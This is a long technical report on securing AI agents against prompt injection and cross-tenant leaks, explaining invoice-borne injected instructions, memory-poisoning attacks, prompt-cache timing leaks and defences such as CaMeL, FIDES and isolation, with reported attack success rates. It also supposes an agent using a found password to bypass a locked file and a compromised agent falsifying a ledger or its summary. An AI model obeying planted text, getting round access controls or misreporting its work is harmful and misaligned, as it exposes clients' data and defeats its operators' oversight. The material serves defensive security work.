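# Securing AI agents by architecture: separate contexts, sandboxed execution and mediated tool calls

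## What can go wrong with an agent, and what the three barriers do

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so it can call tools and act on their results. People use agents to answer mail, keep accounts, query databases and write programs. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, but its tools run with the permissions of the person or company it works for. A stranger's text can therefore set off an action that the stranger had no right to take. Training makes a model less likely to go along with such text, but nobody can yet guarantee that it won't. Securing an agent by architecture means limiting what the agent can do when training fails. Builders rely mainly on three barriers: a separate context for each piece of work, a sandbox around the code the agent runs, and a gateway that checks its requests to tools. The stakes are highest in a service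 with many customers, where one failure can expose one customer's data to another.

### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as a short algorithm in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They wrote it for a family of open-source assistants modelled on a program called OpenClaw, but the outline fits agents in general.

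Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an agent, and an accountant working on client A's books asks it to enter this month's supplier invoices. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any stored memory that looks relevant, the earlier part of the session (one continuous piece of work for one user) and the accountant's request. It passes this text to the model and inspects the output. If the output is a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, the harness carries it out. Here the first call might use a file-reading tool to open the first invoice. The harness appends the invoice's text to the context and runs the model again, and the next output might be a call that writes an entry in client A's ledger. The loop ends when the model signals that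 the task is complete or when the number of steps reaches a limit.

The model only emits text, and the harness carries out actions with whatever permissions its operator gave it. This is why a check between the model's output and the action can work.

Many tools run outside the harness, in programs that other companies wrote. Agents usually discover and call them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own announcement of its July revision, reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), describes three roles. The host is the application that contains the model and corresponds roughly to the harness. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server, a program that offers tools such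 as a database query or a web search. Servers should not see the whole conversation or one another. The host keeps the full history and enforces the security boundaries.

That division leaves much to whoever builds the host. The US National Security Agency complained in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that the protocol made authorisation optional and did not define how to tie a session to an identity. The July revision tightened parts of the authorisation procedure but also removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. A gateway can read the name of the called tool from a header without opening the message, but the arguments are in the body. In the accounting example, the gateway could see from the header that the ledger tool was being called, but would have to read the body to find out whose ledger the call concerned.

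### Instructions and data in one channel

Suppose one invoice from a supplier to client A contains an instruction for the agent to fetch client B's ledger and send it to an outside address. The file-reading tool returns this instruction with the rest of the invoice, so it enters the context after the accountant's request, in the same form as everything else there. The model may then output the correct ledger entry or a tool call for client B's records.

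This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or an email and its writer has no access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chat service and code-completion tools. It argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

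Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's values so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes an instruction from data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). David C reviews the usual countermeasures: detectors for injected text, training that ranks instructions above data, and markings that show the model which parts are data. All of them try to add a distinction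 that the underlying technology lacks, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. The input format therefore can't guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data separate, but how often attacks succeed has to be measured.

### The confused deputy

The name for this kind of failure in computer security, the "confused deputy", is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the company's compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write to the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory,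 and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having both its own permissions and its user's but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that someone induces to use that authority for a person who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written its debugging output only to a file for which the user could supply such a token.

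The accounting agent is like the compiler, and the supplier is like the user who typed the file name. David C doubts that the classical remedies carry over, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy"; *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) has a similar idea in its title. The doubt is fair if the agent holds tokens for both clients' ledgers, because the invoice can lead it to pick the wrong one. The doubt is much weaker if the session holds only a token for client A's ledger, because the agent can still be confused but has no authority over client B's ledger.

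Privilege escalation, a wider term, means getting an action performed that the person or text behind it had no right to request. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency and five partner agencies named it among the risks of agentic systems (CISA, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case involving several agents. A user lets a coordinating agent read an inbox and summarise the invoices. One message contains a payment request, which the coordinating agent forwards to a finance agent without mentioning that it was only allowed to read. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller, but it cannot detect that a line in an email caused the call.

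Requests that expose one customer's data to another often pass an equally valid-looking check. Engineers call each customer organisation on a shared service a tenant, and the set of tenants, records or operations that a user's credential permits is the user's entitlement. The accountant serves both clients, so the accountant's entitlement covers both ledgers. A service that checks only whether this user may read client B's ledger will correctly allow the request, and the supplier gets the data. That check was adequate when the accountant, or code the firm had written, chose the client, but now a model chooses it after reading the supplier's text.

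### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

The barriers apply principles from the 1970s, when large numbers of strangers first shared computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collects eight of them under the heading *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. Least privilege gives every program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

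Saltzer and Schroeder noted that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is awkward for agents. A request for client B's ledger comes from the agent, which acts for the accountant, but the supplier's text prompted it. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier authority check. Sending mail may be well justified at the start of a session but less justified after the agent has read a stranger's document. Under another of their eight principles, least common mechanism, anything several users share is a possible information path between them, and this includes a context or memory that serves two clients.

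*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor to provide complete mediation. This component checks every reference a running program makes to data, programs or devices against what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it for every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test for correctness. Experience led to the size requirement, because operating systems of the day had 100,000 instructions or more, most of them running with full privileges, and Anderson saw no practical way to show that all of that code was correct.

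A language model cannot be its own reference monitor. The text it reads can change its behaviour, so it is not tamper-proof, and it is far too large to verify. A second model that approves the first one's actions has the same defects, although it may catch many attacks. A short program that compares the client named in a tool call with the client named in the session record could meet all three requirements, if the agent cannot reach the ledger any other way and cannot edit the program or the record. Builders often miss these conditions. In the four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text.

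### What to assume about the model

A designer can consider three ways an agent might do the wrong thing. The model may make a mistake, such as confusing two clients with similar names. An outsider may steer it, as the supplier does. Or the model may take a forbidden route to its goal with no attacker involved. For example, if it cannot open a locked file, it may use a password it finds in another folder.

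These views put different demands on a barrier. Errors are not attempts to get past a check, so a check on the usual path will stop most of them. An outside attacker does try to get past it, and Pirch and colleagues assume one who knows the agent's source code, default settings and tool names. This attacker still has to work through messages, files and web pages. A model that pursues its own route is already inside the system. It reads the error message after each refusal and can write a program to try something else. Anderson drew much the same contrast among human users in 1972, reporting that systems gave some protection against accidental violations and almost none against deliberate ones, and that a user who could program the machine was the most dangerous.

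Pirch and colleagues take the most pessimistic view and treat the model as "a completely untrusted component". They argue that a harness should stay secure whatever the model does, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users do, even users who have fallen for a fraud. They have manipulated models in mind, but the assumption also covers a model that goes wrong unprompted, because it allows for any output. It also simplifies the analysis, because the designer can ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools instead of guessing which sentence in an invoice might manipulate the model. David C recommends measuring the worst case the same way.

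The assumption is not an estimate of how often models are compromised, and better training still reduces how often an attack reaches the barriers. The barriers cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with the authority it needs for its work. A compromised agent with write access to client A's ledger can falsify that ledger or give the accountant a false summary of it. Reducing the agent's authority further would soon prevent it from doing some of its work. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The supplier has no rights over client A's books, so an agent that followed the rule strictly could read the supplier's invoice but not enter it in the ledger.

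### The barriers and the five boundaries

Each barrier protects against the invoice in a different way. With a separate context, the session for client A starts without client B's records in its conversation, memory or working files, so the agent has none of them to send, though it can still request them through a tool. All tool calls must pass through the gateway, a separate program. It would compare the client in the call's arguments with the client for whom the accountant opened the session, and refuse the request because they differ. It would also refuse to send mail to an address outside the firm's approved list. The sandbox guards against attempts to bypass the tools. It is an execution environment, often a container or a small virtual machine, that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. If the agent wrote a program to open client B's folder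 and upload the contents, the folder would not be there and the program could not connect to the outside address.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agent attacks and defences and sorts it by five boundaries where separation can fail. This report illustrates each boundary with an example from the invented firm.

| Boundary | What should hold | A failure at the accounting firm |
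|---|---|---|
| User-agent | A user's input stays a request and does not override the developer's rules | An accountant talks the agent out of the firm's standing instructions |
| Agent-tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | A currency-conversion service returns instructions along with the exchange rate |
| Agent-execution | Something checks a decision before it becomes an action | A program the agent wrote reads stored passwords |
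| Agent-agent | One agent's message does not command another | A payments agent obeys a forwarded request without checking it |
| System-environment | Outside content remains an observation | The supplier's invoice redirects the agent |

Many attacks cross several boundaries, so Jing and colleagues assign each attack to the boundary that was violated first. They give every interface *i* a contract Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which sets the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass across it. A transfer violates isolation only if it carries more than the contract allows. In a causal chain of transfers (x₁, …, xₙ), the earliest violated interface is the primary boundary, and later violations count as propagation. By this rule, the invoice attack begins at the system-environment boundary, where the agent treats the supplier's line as a command instead of an observation. It then spreads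 to the agent-tool boundary when the agent calls for client B's ledger.

The best place to stop an attack may be later than where it begins. Defending the system-environment boundary depends largely on the model keeping the supplier's text separate from the accountant's request, which no model can guarantee. The gateway and the sandbox act later, where ordinary software can check a client's name or a network address against a list. Researchers have tested these later stages less thoroughly. Jing and colleagues found fairly mature benchmarks for attacks at the user-agent and system-environment boundaries, but much less systematic work on checking actions before execution, isolating agents from one another, and attacks that spread from one boundary to the next.

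## Give each session its own context, memory and files

A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it retains nothing from one call to the next. Text from an earlier session reaches the model only if the harness puts it into the new context. Ordinary software can therefore keep sessions apart reliably, but it has to account for the many places where an agent saves text. If an accounting agent works on client A's books in the morning and client B's in the afternoon, part of A's ledger may remain in a transcript, a memory file or a temporary folder, and it can enter B's session from any of them.

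### Where data can cross between sessions

| Carrier | How it leaks | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The harness loads one session's transcript into another | Store each transcript under a key for client, user and session |
| Long-term memory | A fact or a planted instruction from one session returns in a later one | Give each user and client a separate store, and record where every entry came from |
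| Search index | A search for similar text returns another client's documents | Build one index per client, or filter by client before searching |
| Result cache | The software reuses an answer about one client for the same question about another | Include the client and the user in the cache key |
| Working directory | Files remain when the next session starts | Start with an empty workspace and delete it at the end |
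| Logs | An agent reads text that the system recorded from another session | Let the agent add entries but not read or change them |
| Model provider's prompt cache | A fast response reveals that someone else recently sent the same text | Keep a separate cache for each client |

A key is the label under which software files a record. A key containing only the user's name would not separate client A's records from client B's, because the same accountant serves both. The harness should take the user from the login and the client from the file the accountant opened. If the model supplies either value, a line in an invoice the model reads can change it.

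Deleting files at the end of a session is less reliable than starting each session from a known empty workspace, because a session that crashes may never reach its clean-up step. Logs are harder to handle this way because a firm often has to keep them. In most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues surveyed, the log was a plain file that a malicious tool could overwrite. They recommend giving only the harness write access, using storage that makes tampering evident, and limiting which user data the harness records.

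### Non-interference

Computer scientists have an exact name for the goal, non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. In plain words, what user 2 sees is the same whatever user 1 does. Let *b* stand for everything user 2 does, and let *a* and *a′* be any two things that user 1 might do, including nothing at all. If V₂ is everything user 2 can observe, the requirement is

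V₂(*a*, *b*) = V₂(*a′*, *b*) for every *a*, *a′* and *b*.

A model's output is partly random and its response times vary, so for an agent the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution.

The equation covers both leaks and sabotage. V₂ depends on user 1's input if user 2 can find out a balance that user 1 typed in, or if user 1 can plant an instruction that alters user 2's answers.

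It also gives a way to find the component at fault. User 2's view is V₂ = F(*b*, *s*₂, *g*), where *s*₂ is the state that belongs to user 2 alone and *g* is everything the two users share. User 1 can interfere only by changing *g*, and only if F depends on the part that changed. A table of tax rates that every session reads but none can edit is therefore harmless. A memory that every session reads and writes lets user 1 interfere, and so does a cache that responds faster to user 2 because user 1 has filled it.

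Most services cannot meet this requirement if it is taken literally, because one user's heavy workload slows down everyone else on a shared server, and that counts as interference. A designer therefore has to decide which observations matter. Answers, files and error messages always do, and the experiments on prompt caches below show that timing sometimes does.

### What four open-source agents shared

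Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems to see which established protections agents lack. In their comparison, the model corresponds to a user, the harness to the kernel (the core of an operating system), a tool to a system call, and the context to memory. An operating system gives every running program its own memory, and when programs are chained together, each passes on only its output.

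None of the four agents studied (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) had a deliberate isolation policy. Successive tools shared one context, so whatever the first tool returned was still there when the model chose the arguments for the fifth. A harness sometimes summarised a context that had grown too long, which could remove old text, but only as a side effect.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a limited context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output. At the accounting firm, one context would hold the supplier's invoice and return a name, a date and an amount. A second context would receive those values and write the ledger entry without containing the invoice. The harness could also clean or summarise each output before passing it on, and label every fragment with its origin. They argue that this design is feasible, but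 they did not build it or measure how many tasks it would break. Its value would depend on how narrow the channels are, because a free-text "notes" field could carry the supplier's instruction into the second context.

Pirch and colleagues tested whether four agents kept different users' data separate. One user gave the agent a secret, and another user then asked for it over the messaging channel. Running on default or recommended settings, all four agents disclosed the secret within three attempts. Three of the four also let the second user alter the first user's data. NemoClaw runs the entire agent inside a sandbox, which protected the agent's source code and the credentials stored on the machine. The sandbox didn't protect the users' data from each other, because both users' data sat together inside it. The missing barrier was a separate session store and tool workspace for each user,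 which the researchers suggest adding.

Using a better model did not fix the problem. In a repeat of the test on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the model returned only a redacted version of the secret, but it had already retrieved the original. On OpenClaw, the same model revealed the secret.

### A separate model context for each app

An earlier design, *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), separates apps inside the session. Each third-party app has its own model instance, context and memory, in a module called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request and sends it to the right spoke. When one app needs another, its spoke asks the hub, which checks the message's format and asks the user for permission before relaying it. A malicious email can still mislead the email app's model, but that model cannot directly access the user's cloud drive.

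Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. In each attack, an app tried to take over another app or steal data from it or from the system. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and every one of those requests carried a warning. The experiment did not measure how users respond to the warnings, and a user who approved every request would have let the 7.6% through.

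Isolation cost no accuracy on the benchmarks that used apps. It did cost time. The headline figure is an overhead below 30% for 75.73% of queries, but 42 of the 103 queries needed no app at all. The averages by type of task are more useful to a builder:

| Type of query | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several independent apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
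| Several apps exchanging data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Queries that used ten or more apps took 127 seconds instead of 58. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, the model bill was 1.85 times as high. Nearly all the extra time went on planning and fetching memory, which each spoke has to do for itself. The tests started every spoke afresh, so a system that kept spokes running would be faster, but they also granted permissions automatically, and a real user would need time to read the requests. Models have become much faster and cheaper since 2024, but the doubling for jobs that span several apps comes from repeated work and will shrink only if builders remove that work.

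### Poisoned memory

Shared long-term memory breaks non-interference because one user's session writes what another user's session reads. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out. It targets agents that save each request with the reasoning that answered it, then retrieve the most similar records as worked examples for new requests. The attacker cannot edit the store, but asks questions that lead the agent to write and save misleading examples. When another user later asks for patient A's prescription, the agent imitates those examples and fetches patient B's.

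Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests left a bad record in memory, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests then followed the attacker's reasoning. Averages for individual set-ups ranged from 57% to 99%. The memories started empty or nearly empty, which probably helped the attacker. On one set of hospital data, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% on the other set of hospital data and for the shopping agent.

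Screening the requests worked badly. GPT-4o, given a general instruction to flag anything risky, caught 123 of 135 attack requests on the first hospital data set but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the shop, it caught only 53 of 135 attack requests. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing up memory may be more durable than generic prompt filtering.

MINJA assumes that all users share one memory, so any customer can attack another. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker must first take over the victim's account. Dong and colleagues object that separate memories would not stop someone who does this, which is true, but that person can already act as the victim. Separating memories is still a large improvement for little work, since the builder only has to add a user key to the memory store.

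Giving each user a separate memory does not stop an attack that arrives in the user's own email. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) studied an email assistant owned by one trusted user. The attacker sends a single email, which the assistant reads during a routine session, and the assistant saves an instruction from it to memory without anyone noticing. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, perhaps 100 sessions later. The assistant then forwards the user's message to the attacker.

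Das and colleagues tested four kinds of memory: an explicit list of facts, the Mem0 system, which extracts facts automatically, a searchable index of old conversations, and a long context that drops its oldest text. They refined the attack emails with an automated search and tested the best ones on cases not used in the search. Each figure below is based on 60 runs. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the kind of memory, and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. The order of the harmless sessions changed some results greatly, so small differences between kinds of memory are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

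The attack works because a memory entry is saved without a record of its source. The harness inserts saved memories into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Models are trained to give the system prompt more weight than a tool's output, so a sentence that arrived in a stranger's email returns with more authority than it had at first. The memory store therefore needs to record where each entry came from.

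One defence that Das and colleagues tested uses such a record. The harness marks a session as tainted once the session has read the inbox. It then marks everything that session saves, and taints any later session that retrieves a marked entry. A tainted session cannot send mail. Das and colleagues proved non-interference for this two-session attack, and no attack succeeded in their tests. The proof assumes that the mark always follows the data, so it does not cover an agent that copies tainted content into an unmarked memory.

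Developers should test such a block without waiting for a model to fall for the attack. *PerMIT*, a memory defence from October 2026, describes a probe that takes an address read from poisoned memory and tries to pass it directly to the email tool. Passing this test is evidence that the block works, even if the next model is easier to mislead.

### Timing leaks from prompt caches

The last carrier in the table is the model provider's prompt cache. Before answering, a model computes intermediate values for every token of the prompt. Providers store these values for a while and reuse them when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text, which makes the answer arrive sooner. Customers cannot read each other's text from the cache, but the response time shows whether it held a matching text. *CachePrune* (2026) reduces what an attacker learns to a function R(*p*), which is 1 if a test prompt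 *p* reuses stored values and 0 if it does not. An ordinary customer can estimate R(*p*) by timing responses. Non-interference fails if R(*p*) depends on what other people have sent.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and applied it to 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured the time until the first token came back. They compared 250 such times with 250 times for entirely new prompts. If the first account has no influence on the second, both sets of times come from the same distribution, written D_hit = D_miss. This is the non-interference equation applied to a single observation. They rejected this equality only when chance would produce such a difference less than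 once in 100 million tests.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them. A negative result in such an audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek was caching each user's prompts separately at the time, but the timing tests did not detect it.

How much an attacker can learn is less certain. Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about a long prompt but could not reconstruct an unknown one token by token, because one wrong token ruins the match and each guess is itself cached. They thought prompts built from a known template would be easier targets, and agents send many of these, with a long fixed opening followed by a name or a number. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) cites three later or parallel attacks with success rates of up to 100%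 against unprotected serving software. Addagada also measured one current server program and found that the first token of a cached prompt arrived after about 22% of the usual delay, a difference that is easy to see on a quiet network.

A separate cache for each user removes the leak between users. Gu and colleagues expected this to reduce performance only slightly, since different people rarely send prompts with the same long opening. That is truer of chat than of agents, whose sessions may all begin with the same pages of instructions and tool descriptions. Some systems therefore share only text that a classifier labels harmless, but as *Mirage* (2026) points out, text labelled sensitive must still be processed in full for every user. Addagada's alternative mixes a secret value for each customer into the cache key at the point where prompts start to differ, so that customers share only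 the cache for the common opening. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit, though the figure comes from a simulation that used the measured delays.

### What platforms separate by default

The large providers now keep each customer's prompt caches separate. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions, and Google Cloud confines caches for the Claude models it hosts to one project. Sharing within those limits is normal. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, members of one organisation can use the same caches, and caching starts automatically for prompts longer than 1,024 tokens. Calls through OpenAI's Agents API follow the same rules, according to its caching guide, so starting a new agent session does not create a separate cache.

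This matters to a software company that serves many accounting firms through one account, because the provider treats the firms as a single organisation and does not separate them by default. The firms' staff would have to measure delays through the company's own application, which blurs the signal. To separate the firms, the company can set up an organisation, subscription or project for each one, or begin every prompt with a random string unique to the firm, since a cache matches only identical openings. Either method gives up the savings from caching the instructions that the firms share. The risk also depends on how long the provider keeps a cache. Microsoft usually clears its standard cache after 5 to 10 minutes without use, but its extended option can keep entries for up to 24 hours.

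Platforms differ much more in how they run sessions. Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's hosted service for agents, is designed to run each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and to destroy the machine afterwards. This keeps working files and temporary data separate between sessions, but it cannot protect a memory store or search index outside the machine that the builder has connected to every session. OpenClaw, by contrast, runs on its owner's computer without a sandbox by default, and Pirch and colleagues found that it does not separate data from the different people who message it. An owner who uses it alone may never notice, but a team that connects it to a group's messaging accounts needs a separate instance for each person.

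### What a fresh context forgets

Developers add memory because agents work better with it. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), memory preserves a user's preferences, the course of earlier work, resolved ambiguities, and facts about the field. Without memory, an accounting agent will ask again every month which account a supplier's charges belong to, or guess.

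Das and colleagues measured the loss in task performance as well as the protection. They scored the assistant on seven kinds of task and averaged the results. The figures below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every row except the first uses the searchable index of old conversations.

| What the agent may remember | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 5% |
| Everything | 99% | 85% |
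| Only the user's own messages | 89% | 5% |
| Nothing from a session after it reads the inbox | 71% | 5% |
| Entries of at most 80 characters | 89% | 30% |
| Everything, but tainted sessions cannot send mail | 71% | 0% |

The drop to 18% overstates what most agents would lose, because six of the seven kinds of task were designed to exercise memory. An agent that enters invoices one at a time would lose less. The averages also don't show which tasks fail. Under the last rule, the assistant could not reply to mail it had read unless the user stepped in, which would make it useless to many people. An assistant that stores only the user's messages can still reply, but it forgets its own earlier suggestions. When Das and colleagues weighted the tasks for different kinds of user, storing only the user's messages worked best for heavy email work, while the ban on saving anything after reading the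 inbox suited users who mainly wanted recall.

For most business agents, the choice is therefore what kind of memory to use. The accounting firm could store client A's supplier names and account codes in fixed fields. Each entry would be saved only after the accountant confirms it. The agent could still assign the supplier's charges to the right account next month. An instruction to send out a ledger would not fit in an account code, although a short enough one did fit in 80 characters of free text.

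## Keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

Separate sessions keep client B's records out of client A's context, but not the supplier's invoice, which belongs there because the accountant asked the agent to read it. Several designs therefore divide the context again within the session, so that the model choosing the actions either never reads the supplier's text or loses access to its most powerful tools after reading it.

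Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues state the principle behind these designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025): once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with today's kind of language model, so they ask what useful work a restricted agent can do and describe six ways to restrict one.

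### Six patterns and what each gives up

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into predefined actions and never sees their results | The agent cannot react to what it finds, and developers must foresee every action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The agent cannot add a step later, and outside text can still alter the arguments of planned calls |
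| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into one small question per document |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text and returns its answers as named placeholders | The planner cannot adapt to what the text says, and the answers may be false |
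| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes a whole program that calls tools and quarantined models | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot draw on details of the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. A separate model processes each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, as they could by writing a real invoice, but cannot use it to make the agent send a different file.

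Committing to a plan before reading untrusted text protects an agent only partially. Suppose an assistant commits to using only a search command and a command that moves files. An injected instruction can't add a third command, but it may still direct those two to confidential files and a public network drive. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity, which means that the program takes only permitted steps, from data-flow integrity, which means that only permitted sources influence the values those steps use. A fixed plan provides only control-flow integrity.

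Context minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the harness then deletes the request, so the instruction is gone by the time the model writes the offer.

### CaMeL step by step

Willison proposed the division into a privileged and a quarantined model in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found a gap in that design and closed it with CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

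The privileged model receives the accountant's request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoice. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the request to enter this month's invoices for client A, a simplified program might be:

```
for file in list_invoices(client="A", month="December"):
    text = read_file(file)
    entry = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the supplier, date and amount", text, schema=Entry)
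    write_ledger(client="A", entry=entry)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. The file-reading tool returns the invoice, including the supplier's instruction to fetch client B's ledger, and the interpreter stores it in `text`. Only the quarantined model receives this text, not the privileged model. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it has no tools and can return only a supplier, a date and an amount. No line of the program opens client B's ledger or sends mail, so neither can happen, even though the accountant's entitlement covers both clients.

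The interpreter also tracks where each value came from. Here `entry` comes from a stranger's document, while the choice of client A's ledger comes from the accountant. CaMeL records these origins in tags called capabilities, which describe data and are not the access tokens that Hardy proposed. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The firm's policy could allow an amount from an invoice into a ledger but require the accountant to choose the ledger.

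This tracking closes the gap in the dual-model pattern. Suppose the accountant asks the agent to send the supplier a confirmation at the address on the invoice. The privileged model plans the email correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The email then goes to the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the invoice. If the policy allows only approved recipients and the address is not on the list, the system stops and prompts the accountant for approval.

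### Information-flow labels and FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time instead of fixing the whole program in advance as CaMeL does. FIDES labels every piece of data and uses the labels to decide which tools the agent may still call.

A label has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is

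ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

where ⊔, the join, keeps the stricter result of each part. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. At the accounting firm, the labels might combine like this:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's invoice to client A | U | Accountant, client A |
| Client B's ledger | T | Accountant, client B |
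| Summary of both | U | Accountant |

Two rules use these labels. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the planner chose it in a context free of untrusted text. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data out only if every recipient may read that data. Formally, each tool *f* has a limit π_f on the decision to call it and a limit πᵢ on each argument. For a given call, the decision has label ℓ and each argument has label ℓᵢ. The call goes ahead if ℓ ⊑ π_f and every ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ, where ⊑ means "at most as strict as".

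How a builder combines the rules affects whether customers' data stays separate. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES so that tools that send data need to satisfy only one of the two rules. That stops the supplier, but not an accountant who confuses two clients and asks the agent to send client B's ledger to client A, because the decision to send it is trusted. A firm that also wants to prevent this mistake must require both rules.

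If every invoice entered the planner's context, the agent would lose access to its consequential tools after reading the first one. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only their names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool unread, ask a quarantined model to extract something from it, or read it and accept the resulting restrictions. Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise that limits the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or choosing from a fixed list. A policy can let the planner see such an answer, since one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction. An assistant could then check whether an email asks for a meeting before creating a calendar event. Their tests did not include this limit.

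### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a suite of 97 tasks and 629 security test cases set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. Each security case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, which the suite plants in data the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

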